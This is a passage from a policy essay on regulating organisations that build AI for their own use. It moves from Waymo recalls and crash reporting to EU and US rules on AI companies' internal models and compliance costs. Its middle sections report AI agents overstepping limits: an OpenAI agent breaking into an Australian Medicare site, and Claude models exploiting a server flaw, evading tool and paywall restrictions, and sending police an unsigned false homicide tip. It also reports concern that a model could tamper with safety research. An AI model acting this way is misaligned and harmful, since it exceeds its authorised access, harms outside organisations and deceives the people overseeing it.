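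Waymo's chief safety officer called the recall "voluntary" in a statement reported by Michigan Public (2025). It was voluntary in that NHTSA had not ordered it, but a manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must report the defect. Waymo was also under pressure from the school district in Austin, Texas, which had counted 19 incidents and complained that the company's updates were not working, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

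All the cars had the new software before Waymo filed, so the filing didn't repair any of them. Its main use was to record what the fault was and when Waymo said it had been fixed by. NHTSA later used that date to check the fix. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025. The Dutch benefits agency never had to publish a dated statement about its model that anyone could check in this way.

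### Waymo's recalls up to November 2026

Waymo's recalls have grown with its fleet, from 1,212 vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) to 4,488 in each of two recalls in November 2026. These are six of them:

| Date of report | What the cars did | Vehicles | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software update, made before the report |
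| December 2025 | Drove on before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | 3,067 | Software update, which NHTSA is now investigating |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final fix still in development at the time |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, complete by 29 June |
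| November 2026 | Did not always obey hand signals from police at intersections | 4,488 | Software update, complete by 6 November |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 4,488 | None yet; Waymo has stopped freeway rides |

The flood recall began with one empty car that drove into deep water on a 40 mph road on 20 April. Waymo restricted the fleet the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because that restriction was only an interim measure, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy. Although Waymo owned all the vehicles, NHTSA also reminded it to submit a draft letter to their owners.

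Waymo's freeway problem shows that recall duties can fail even when a company complies. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo limited freeway driving, changed the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

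California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo halted freeway rides nationwide and filed the two November recalls on the 19th. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix.

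The state forced the cars off California's freeways. A company needs the state's permission to run driverless cars in California, and the state can withdraw that permission quickly. NHTSA, the federal regulator, would have had to establish a defect before it could order a recall.

These recalls do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, because a recall records a fault rather than an injury, and a company that watches its fleet closely will find more faults. Rivers notes that Waymo puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers.

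### The death in Tempe

Recalls are of little use when a fatal crash is the first sign of a danger. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, which was still under development. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, published its findings in 2019. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. The operator was looking at a phone, and Uber had disabled the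 Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but found that Uber's poor safety management had contributed. The company's self-driving unit had:

- no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan
- inadequate procedures for assessing risks
- no adequate protection against operators growing complacent, though about five months earlier it had cut their number from two per car to one
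- recordings that would have let managers check whether operators were paying attention, which they rarely did

Nobody outside Uber had to examine any of this before the car went on the road. NHTSA invited companies to publish safety self-assessments but did not require them or evaluate the ones it received. Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval to test. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as another contributing factor. It recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the self-assessments, and that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing the risks before testing.

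Uber probably already counted as a manufacturer in 2018, since it had built a driving system and installed it in cars. Recall law therefore applied to it but did not require a safety plan or a second operator. An outside reviewer could have asked about both in an afternoon. The reviewer might have missed the classification fault, which depended on details of the software, but a second person watching the road might have compensated for the fault.

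Uber also faced little legal punishment afterwards. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal rules on how such cars should behave are still unfinished. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing them.

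### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies with automated vehicles to report their crashes. It applies to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names in it, currently 106. A named company that runs a fleet therefore has to report even if it didn't make the software or sell anything. The order also covers driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, under somewhat narrower rules.

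NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current version, which dates from 2025. For fully automated driving systems, the duties are:

| Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or the crash involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days after the company learns of it |
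| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or it struck something | 15th of the following month |

A company has to report a crash only if the driving system was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Even an unverified allegation must be reported, whether it comes from the company's own sensors, a customer or a newspaper. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, the kind of collision that must be reported within five days.

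NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year from 67 companies with automated driving systems. At two hours each, plus a few updates, that averages about 166 hours a year per company, roughly a month's work for one person. The 2025 version of the reporting requirement reduced the work by dropping reports of some minor crashes, duplicate reports, and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

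NHTSA publishes the data, but companies may ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) objects that the descriptions are valuable to researchers and the public. Without them, an outsider may know that a car hit a cyclist but not how. NHTSA declined to require independent verification of the reports, arguing that this would delay them and that it already compares them with police reports, news coverage and complaints. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

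The order covers only physical impacts, so a company does not have to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or drives through an empty construction zone. Two of the faults that led to Waymo's recalls could therefore have continued for months without a report under the order. NHTSA considered adding near-misses but decided that reporting them would be too much work for companies.

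### Why NHTSA can enforce these duties

Outsiders noticed those faults because the cars drive in public. Traffic law already defines such mistakes for both human and automated drivers, so a parent, road worker or police officer who sees a car pass a school bus's stop arm or a row of cones can tell that it is wrong without access to the software. NHTSA can therefore learn of incidents from several independent sources, and a company that left one out of its reports would risk being contradicted.

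NHTSA can also count the fleet. Every car has an identification number, and Waymo knows which software each one runs. NHTSA could calculate the rate of failures around stopped school buses, as well as the total, by asking how often the cars had encountered them. It doesn't collect mileage under its crash order, so the public data can't be used to calculate a comparable crash rate, but it can request mileage in an investigation.

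Owning the fleet also makes a recall easier. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 13 days, whereas a carmaker may have to find thousands of owners and persuade them to visit a dealer. But one faulty update can reach thousands of cars on public roads, so the usual argument for lighter duties, that an own-use builder's faults do not spread to other organizations, is weak here.

Regulators can get much less evidence about a hiring model than about a robotaxi, and they may get even less about an AI company's internal use of an unreleased model. The public doesn't see an employer's software reject 9,500 applications. The employer could log every ranking so that an authority could count the rejections, but to find the mistaken ones, someone would have to read a sample of the rejected applications and judge them without seeing the ranking.

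## AI companies that use their own unreleased models

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are vendors because they sell access to their models, but they also build AI for their own use. They use new models inside the company before releasing them, and may never release some. Researchers call this internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally six months before the public got access, according to Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

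### What the models do inside the company

Staff can use these models for legal and personnel work, but the most important uses are writing software and doing AI research. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. Google DeepMind's coding agent, AlphaEvolve, made Google's data centres more efficient and sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on.

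The version that staff use can differ a lot from the public one. Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but company researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Customers use the model through a metered and logged interface, whereas employees may be able to change its standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code and start training runs. Companies accept these differences because they know who the users are and because the safeguards hinder some research.

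An internal model with wide access to a company's systems poses a risk that a hiring tool or a sepsis model does not. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access to tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The tampering would not immediately hurt anyone outside the company, but it might later lead the company to release a dangerous model that it believed was safe. Kwon and Casper similarly argue that internal models help determine what a company will sell next and how soon, so the public has an interest in them even if every released product is safe.

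### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The EU AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system into service for their own use in the EU. On that wording, an AI company that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding agent is the agent's provider, just as an employer is the provider of its own ranking tool. Pistillo finds other grounds for covering internal use. The Act applies to deployers located in the EU, and to companies elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU. It could therefore cover a research system that runs only in California if the company's European staff work with its results.

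The EU AI Act's coverage of in-house systems has limited effect here, because its heavy duties for systems apply only to listed high-risk uses, which include neither coding nor AI research. The relevant duties are those for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but it is disputed whether they apply to a model that the company keeps to itself.

Companies have a good argument that the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't apply to models they haven't released. Article 2(1)(a) covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, and does not mention putting them into service. Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, adds that the duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential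 for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

One of Pistillo's two replies is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a company's use of a model in its own business. Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

The other reply, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, relies on a different sentence in Recital 97. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model needs an interface, tools and permissions to write code or run experiments, and once it has them it is part of a system, so nearly every useful internal model would be covered. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, since the Act would apply to an internal system built on a narrow,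 less capable model but not to one built on the company's most powerful model.

The argument's weakness is that both sentences are in the same recital. The exemption for internal processes applies "in any case", which suggests that it still holds when the company has built the model into a system. Pistillo quotes the exemption in a footnote but does not test the argument against it. Pistillo also notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. But the recital's conditions apply to that example, so it doesn't cover every internal use.

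The answer therefore probably depends on what the company does with the model:

- A model that ranks the company's own staff for promotion affects their rights, so it is covered.
- A model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot is arguably essential to that product.
- A model that helps to train the next model is harder to place. The company could say that no product depends on it yet, and a regulator could answer that the next product will.
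- A model that summarises internal meetings is probably exempt.

### The research exemptions

Companies can also argue that their work with internal models is research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because "sole" excludes a model that also does other work and the preamble distinguishes product-oriented research from scientific research.

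The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of the substance a year, while scaling up production counts as product-oriented. Applying the same distinction to AI would exempt a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the fault, but not a system that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently.

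The comparison is useful but has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. Some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN. EU data protection law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research, a broad interpretation that would suit AI companies much better. A project's purpose can also be hard to determine, because a discovery about how models learn may later be used in a product.

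Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system is put into service or placed on the market. Pistillo argues that this doesn't exempt internal deployment, because it covers only work done before anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company. The exemption does leave training and most testing outside the Act, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which might include a company's tests of an agent on the open internet.

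The dispute matters most for a model that never leaves the company. If the company eventually sells a covered model and has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, it must assess the model's risks over its whole life, including the period before release. Even if the Act covers a model that is never released, Kwon and Casper find that regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, because the code requires the detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market.

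### What California, New York and Illinois require

American state laws are clearer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use by name, and impose their main duties on large developers of the most advanced models. Kwon and Casper describe their provisions as nearly identical, but they differ on deadlines, whistleblowers and registration:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
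|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Public safety framework | Must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that evades oversight | The same |
| Risk review | Before release or extensive internal use | The same |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | To the state every quarter, in confidence | The same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
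| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle the risk of such incidents, and an anonymous internal channel | No provision |
| Registration | None | Every two years |

California's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works with an internal model every day might not qualify, even though they may be the first to see it do something alarming. New York's law has no equivalent, though staff there may have some protection under general employment law.

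Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state law requires such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, including employers that build their own hiring tools, so Illinois's audit rule for large AI developers will be stricter.

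### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper examined the EU and US rules as of January 2026 and found three gaps in how those rules treat internal use. Later developments have narrowed one of these gaps.

The scope of the rules is unclear. In the EU it depends on the arguments above, which Pistillo still considered open in May. California and New York require a risk review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. The threshold presumably lies somewhere between twenty researchers trying a model for a week and 2,000 engineers relying on it daily. A company can cross it without deciding to, like the employer whose recruiters gradually came to trust a test version. Kwon and Casper suggest tests based on facts instead of labels, such as whether the company relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. A cap on the total computation used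 to run the model before review would be easier to check, but it would track the danger less closely.

The rules also require assessments at fixed moments, while internal models keep changing. A company has to keep a public product fairly stable because customers depend on it, but it has no similar constraint on an internal model. If a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools, by March the model may be able to do things that nobody assessed. The company sends the state a summary every quarter, but it decides which changes are large enough to disclose sooner. The Illinois audit happens only once a year. The EU's code handles this better because it ties reassessment to events such as access to new tools. But the company still judges whether a change is material, so a long series of small changes might never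 trigger a reassessment.

The third gap is that regulators lack information. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results, and the laws give the states no technical means of checking the summaries. New York's register, which had opened by November according to The Paypers, will list the companies that build such models but not the models they have. A 2025 federal bill would let the government demand a company's code and model, but officials would first need to know that the model existed. Bank examiners avoid this problem because they have standing access to the bank's list of models.

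The Illinois audits should narrow this gap starting in 2028. How much will depend on whether auditors examine the models staff are using at the time or mainly those on sale.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI had assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to parliament. It then got the Medicare site's server to follow its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)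 counts four Australian government systems that the agent reached.

The table gives dates in Australian time where the records allow it:

| Date | Days after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the site |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site |
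| 11 September | 84 | The agency's security staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the weakness in the site |
| About 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 23 September | 96 | The prime minister tells the United Nations |

Apparently nobody, including OpenAI, knew about the hack for 54 days. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before the agency did. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company admitted to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that it had mishandled the incident. Services Australia was not especially quick either, first contacting OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived.

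The Services Australia breach happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of public products. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as the use of a working system inside the company, which excludes a model still under development. Under that definition, the breach did not arise from internal deployment, and a duty that began when staff started to use the model would have come too late. A duty triggered by effects on other people would have fitted this case better, because the effect on Services Australia was the same whether or not the model counted as deployed.

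### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers testing and everyday work in the company. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude, Anthropic's model: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies, which it did not name publicly, and briefed the White House.

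IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, stating that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area. It left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had no obvious way to tell that a machine had written the tip. Fortune reported in October that this happened in Philadelphia in July, that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been publicly available since 2025. A company's own use of a released model can evidently cause trouble too, and a rule limited to unreleased models would not have covered this case.

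An earlier episode shows how hard it can be for a company to know what its models have done. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had entered other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses a fourth, from January, which the search missed because it overlooked a set of records. Staff came across those records in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

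While preparing to show its records to outsiders, the company found a break-in that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. This is only one example, but it is decent evidence for external review, because having to hand over complete records can expose a gap before the reviewer has read any of them.

### Would any law have required a report?

California's SB 53 was already in force, but it probably did not require companies to report the Medicare breach or the actions described in Anthropic's October report, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after someone gains access to a model's parameters or after the developer loses control of the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The third category is a model deceiving its own developer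 to escape controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Entering a statistics website or sending a false tip to the police falls far short of the harm required by the first two categories, and neither act in itself deceives the developer.

New York's law was not yet in force, and its similar provisions would probably have led to the same result. The EU's code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving models that the Act covers, even models they never release. The Act may well not cover a model that a US company was still training, and it is also doubtful whether this breach was serious enough. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the government's case for introducing one in 2027.

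A broader definition would have helped, though less than the short deadlines suggest. If the Medicare breach had been reportable and the reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's deadline and by 27 August under California's. Both dates are earlier than 10 September but still about two months after the breach. The report would also have gone to an American state government, which would have had to decide whether to tell Services Australia. A deadline that starts at discovery also would not have made Anthropic discover the January incident any sooner. For that, the law would have to require companies to monitor what their models do.

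Robotaxi companies must report even a slight collision with a cyclist within five days. These state laws impose no comparable duty on an AI company whose agent breaks into a government server, unless the consequences are extreme.

### The case against wider duties

AI companies have legitimate secrets, including how they train and test their models, and information given to a regulator can leak or reach competitors through freedom of information laws. This is a good reason to keep reports confidential, but a much weaker reason not to require them at all. Kwon and Casper take the concern seriously, but they note that regulators in other industries have found ways to check confidential information without publishing it. Similarly, Anthropic planned to let some external reviewers read the redacted parts of its April risk report and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

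Disclosure could also weaken security. Foreign spies could use an official list of the most capable unreleased models to learn what to steal and from whom. If the details of an incident are published too early, attackers could use the same weakness before the site's owner has repaired it. Both risks are reasons to tell the affected organization at once and the public later. But companies may not protect their models well if left alone. The strongest protections, such as keeping a model on computers with no internet connection, are expensive and slow down work, and Kwon and Casper argue that competition pushes companies to skip them.

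The most convincing objection is that these duties would hinder safety research. Researchers train models with deliberate faults to learn how to detect them, and use helpful-only models to find out what a model could do if misused. They may make dozens of variants in a week and delete most of them. If each one needed a risk assessment and a technical file, researchers would make far fewer, and the public would be less safe.

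An exemption for research would solve that problem, but a broad one would also have covered the training run that led to the Medicare breach. The chemicals law offers a better dividing line because it reserves lighter treatment for controlled conditions. An experiment that cannot reach the internet or the company's main systems could be exempt from most duties, whatever its purpose. Regulators could require monitoring and incident reports for any experiment that can reach other people's computers, including safety research. Anthropic believes its four cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

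Companies can also point out that internal use puts no paying customer at risk. This is a fair argument against having to write user manuals or standardised disclosures for their own engineers. But it doesn't apply to outsiders such as Services Australia and the Philadelphia police, who were put at risk by a model they hadn't bought and didn't know was there.

None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone, so the argument for heavier vendor duties, such as outside assessment before use, rests mostly on forecasts of what more capable models might do. People who doubt those forecasts can reasonably oppose such duties. But an organization whose server an AI agent has broken into needs to know promptly, whether or not the forecasts are right.

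## What equal duties would cost, and what could replace them

People who agree that an in-house system is risky can still disagree about which duties are worth their cost. Nobody has yet measured the cost of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because most of those duties don't start until December 2027. The available figures are forecasts, and the most detailed one predates the Act.

### The forecasts

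Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated for the European Commission what the planned rules would cost the maker of an average AI system. They assumed that such a system costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement would create, estimated the time each would take from standard tables, and discussed the results with experts and companies:

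| Requirement | Yearly cost for one system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

They expected the total to be about 36% lower by 2025, because companies would do some of this work without a law and would get faster at the rest.

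Quality management costs much more. For a firm with 100 employees and no existing procedures, the study estimates that set-up would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and upkeep €71,400 a year. These figures come largely from one expert. They include €68,000 to €105,000 for initial outside audits and reviews, which the final Act doesn't require for most listed uses. But they exclude lawyers and consultants, who charged €250 to €1,600 an hour, so a hundred hours of advice would add €25,000 to €160,000.

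The figures caused an argument almost at once. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, forecast in 2021 that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. Renda and colleagues had forecast about €1.5 billion for the same year, assuming that a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. By September, a figure of $36 billion for the cost to Europe's economy was appearing in headlines, according to CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study.

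Much of the disagreement was about how many systems would count as high-risk and whether to include the cost of quality management. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the think tank's author included this cost, while Commission staff called doing so misleading because most companies that make AI already have quality management procedures. A medical software company may have them, but a retailer that builds one hiring tool is much less likely to, so the Commission's totals probably understate the cost to own-use builders.

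The think tank also claimed that a business with up to 50 employees could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, a claim the Commission rejected, according to Tech Monitor. The study's own range for a 50-person firm is €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the firm already has a quality management system. Its highest figure for a 100-person firm is about €401,000.

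When the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties in November 2025, it kept its original cost estimate of €100 million to €500 million a year for all providers together, plus about €100 million for verification. It added that costs would be about 34% higher without harmonised standards, most of which are still unfinished.

The 34% is a weak estimate. It comes from a survey of only 44 companies that had promised to comply early, almost half of them with more than 750 employees, and they were predicting costs rather than reporting them. On this question, 40% of respondents gave no figure, and the Commission appears to have counted them as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57%. The Commission describes the evidence on compliance costs as limited.

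Evidence from 2026 is mostly anecdotal. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, finds that missing standards and delays in setting up authorities have made the burden heavier than expected. The German AI Association, KIBV (2026), quotes an industrial AI company that spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without improving its product, and a small legal technology firm facing about 1,000 pages of rules. The association, which wants lighter rules, calls these cases representative, but two companies are too few to show that. On the other side, the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's estimates of business savings "overly simplistic and one-sided".

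None of these forecasts puts a value on the harm the duties would prevent. The FDA tried to do so for laboratory tests, and its ranges for costs and benefits overlapped.

### One employer against 200 customers

Take the employer that trains its own ranking model (C) and has no quality management for AI. Compare it with a vendor that has the same costs but sells its tool to 200 employers. Over five years, the study's figures give:

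| | Study's full figures | Without outside audits and with the 36% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up quality management | €193,000–330,000 | €125,000–225,000 |
| Running it | €357,000 | €312,000 |
| Meeting the requirements for one system | €146,000 | €94,000 |
| Total | €696,000–833,000 | €531,000–631,000 |
| Own-use builder's share per year | €139,000–167,000 | €106,000–126,000 |
| Share per year of each of the vendor's 200 customers | €700–830 | €530–630 |

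The second column is closer to what the Act requires of a hiring tool. Both columns probably count some documentation twice, and neither includes legal advice or a customer's own duties as deployer.

With 10,000 applications a year, the employer pays €11 to €17 per application for compliance, while a customer of the same size pays 5 to 8 cents. Having recruiters read the 9,500 applications that the model rejects would cost much less than compliance: €19,000 a year, at three minutes each and €40 an hour. If the forecasts are even roughly right, an employer of this size would do better to buy a tool or have people read the applications.

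The result changes if the employer builds ten systems, because it needs only one set of quality management procedures. If maintaining those procedures costs no more than it does for one system, the total falls to about €30,000 to €35,000 per system per year. A large bank with hundreds of models can therefore spread its costs much as an established vendor does, but a new vendor with three customers can't. The number of systems and users matters more here than whether the organization sells its systems.

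The assumed development cost is also out of date. In 2021, the compliance cost of €29,277 was about 17% of the cost of building the average system. If an employer can now fine-tune an open-weight model for €10,000, that compliance cost is nearly three times the cost of building. Compliance should get cheaper too, because AI tools can draft documentation and run tests, but someone still has to check the results.

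### Building or buying to save on compliance

Equal duties give small organizations a reason to buy AI instead of building it. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a report for the UK government, expects some firms that build AI for themselves to buy cheaper AI or switch to other technology. It also expects firms that build their own AI to pass less of the cost on to customers than AI companies would, because their competitors may not face it. The report cites an estimate that 40% of UK firms using AI develop it mainly in-house, and puts their number at more than 100,000. Just finding out what the rules require would cost these firms £37 million in total, at about £160 per system.

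A shift towards buying could help applicants if well-tested products replaced carelessly built in-house tools. But it would also spread each vendor's mistakes to more employers, and it would leave some risks that no vendor sees. Schnurr describes a hospital that buys four systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its score, the second system may start to miss patients in danger, even though nobody has changed it and both products have passed their own assessments.

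An exemption for own-use builders has the opposite effect, but probably a weaker one than people fear. In the example, a customer that builds its own tool to escape the vendor's compliance costs saves at most €830 a year, which is no reason to hire a data team. The exemption is worth much more to:

- a corporate group that can run one model in dozens of subsidiaries
- a vendor that could sell training software and advice instead of a finished tool, so that each customer becomes the builder
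- an organization whose tool would fail the tests, because the exemption lets it keep the tool

There is little evidence that either effect happens in practice. Frontier Economics offers only a forecast, and in Renda and colleagues' study, some small businesses said they might avoid regulated AI. The closest precedent for the exemption comes from American laboratories that built national businesses on tests they never supplied to anyone. The FDA's leniency made that easier, but some of those tests may have been too complicated to sell as kits anyway. The EU will soon provide better evidence if someone records how many employers build their own hiring tools before and after December 2027.

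### Equal duties

EU legislators chose nearly equal duties for high-risk systems, and the FDA argued for them in its 2024 rule on laboratory tests. They reason that a wrong rejection or a missed diagnosis does the same damage whoever built the software. Kwon and Casper add that regulators of other dangerous activities act before anything is sold. Nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before they test anything on people.

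The cost example is the best argument against this position. An employer with one model would pay as much as a vendor with 200 customers, although a fault in the vendor's product could reach 200 times as many applicants.

Supporters can answer that the law can scale duties to an organization's size, as the EU did in July 2026, but the known savings so far are small. The Commission valued the simplified documentation at about €2,000 per system for companies with 250 to 749 employees. It gave no figure for savings from simpler quality management, which accounts for most of the cost. Sharing resources and work might help more. Small businesses suggested to Renda and colleagues that firms could share testing facilities and legal advice. Similarly, 50 town councils with similar benefits models could write one set of procedures together.

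### Full exemption

Colorado's 2026 act exempts organizations that build AI for their own use from a developer's duties, which are mainly to inform customers. The argument for a broader exemption is that a builder knows its own system, suffers when the system works badly, and is already answerable under ordinary law.

That argument fails when the harm falls on other people, such as the good applicant ranked 4,000th. Her right to sue for discrimination, which defenders of an exemption can point to, helps only if she has a reason to suspect the ranking. An employer exempt from testing and disclosure has little incentive to give her one.

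### Duties set by the effect on outsiders

US federal agencies and New York City base duties on what a system does to people, whoever built it. A program that rejects applicants would need testing, but one that summarises meetings would carry no duties. Frontier Economics similarly argues for targeted rules, and warns that costs could become very high if every in-house developer believed the rules applied to it.

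The weak point is that the builder usually decides how much its system matters, as federal agencies do. A more factual test would leave the builder less discretion. An authority can check whether software scores, ranks or filters people, and how many people it processes a year, without judging whether its output was the "principal basis" for a decision.

Such a test would still miss an AI company's internal research model, which makes no decisions about individuals. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) consider small, specialised internal systems unlikely to pose severe risks in most cases, and direct their proposals at the most advanced ones. A law could base the duties for those advanced systems on what they can access or influence, such as other people's computers or the training of the next model.

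Basing duties on effects doesn't remove the fixed cost either. A charity that ranks 200 applicants a year affects them all, but at the costs in the example it would pay more than €500 per applicant. The law would need to reduce the duties when a system affects few people as well as when its effects are small.

### Lighter duties and a register

The EU already takes this approach to medical devices that hospitals make for themselves, which need a public declaration but no outside approval.

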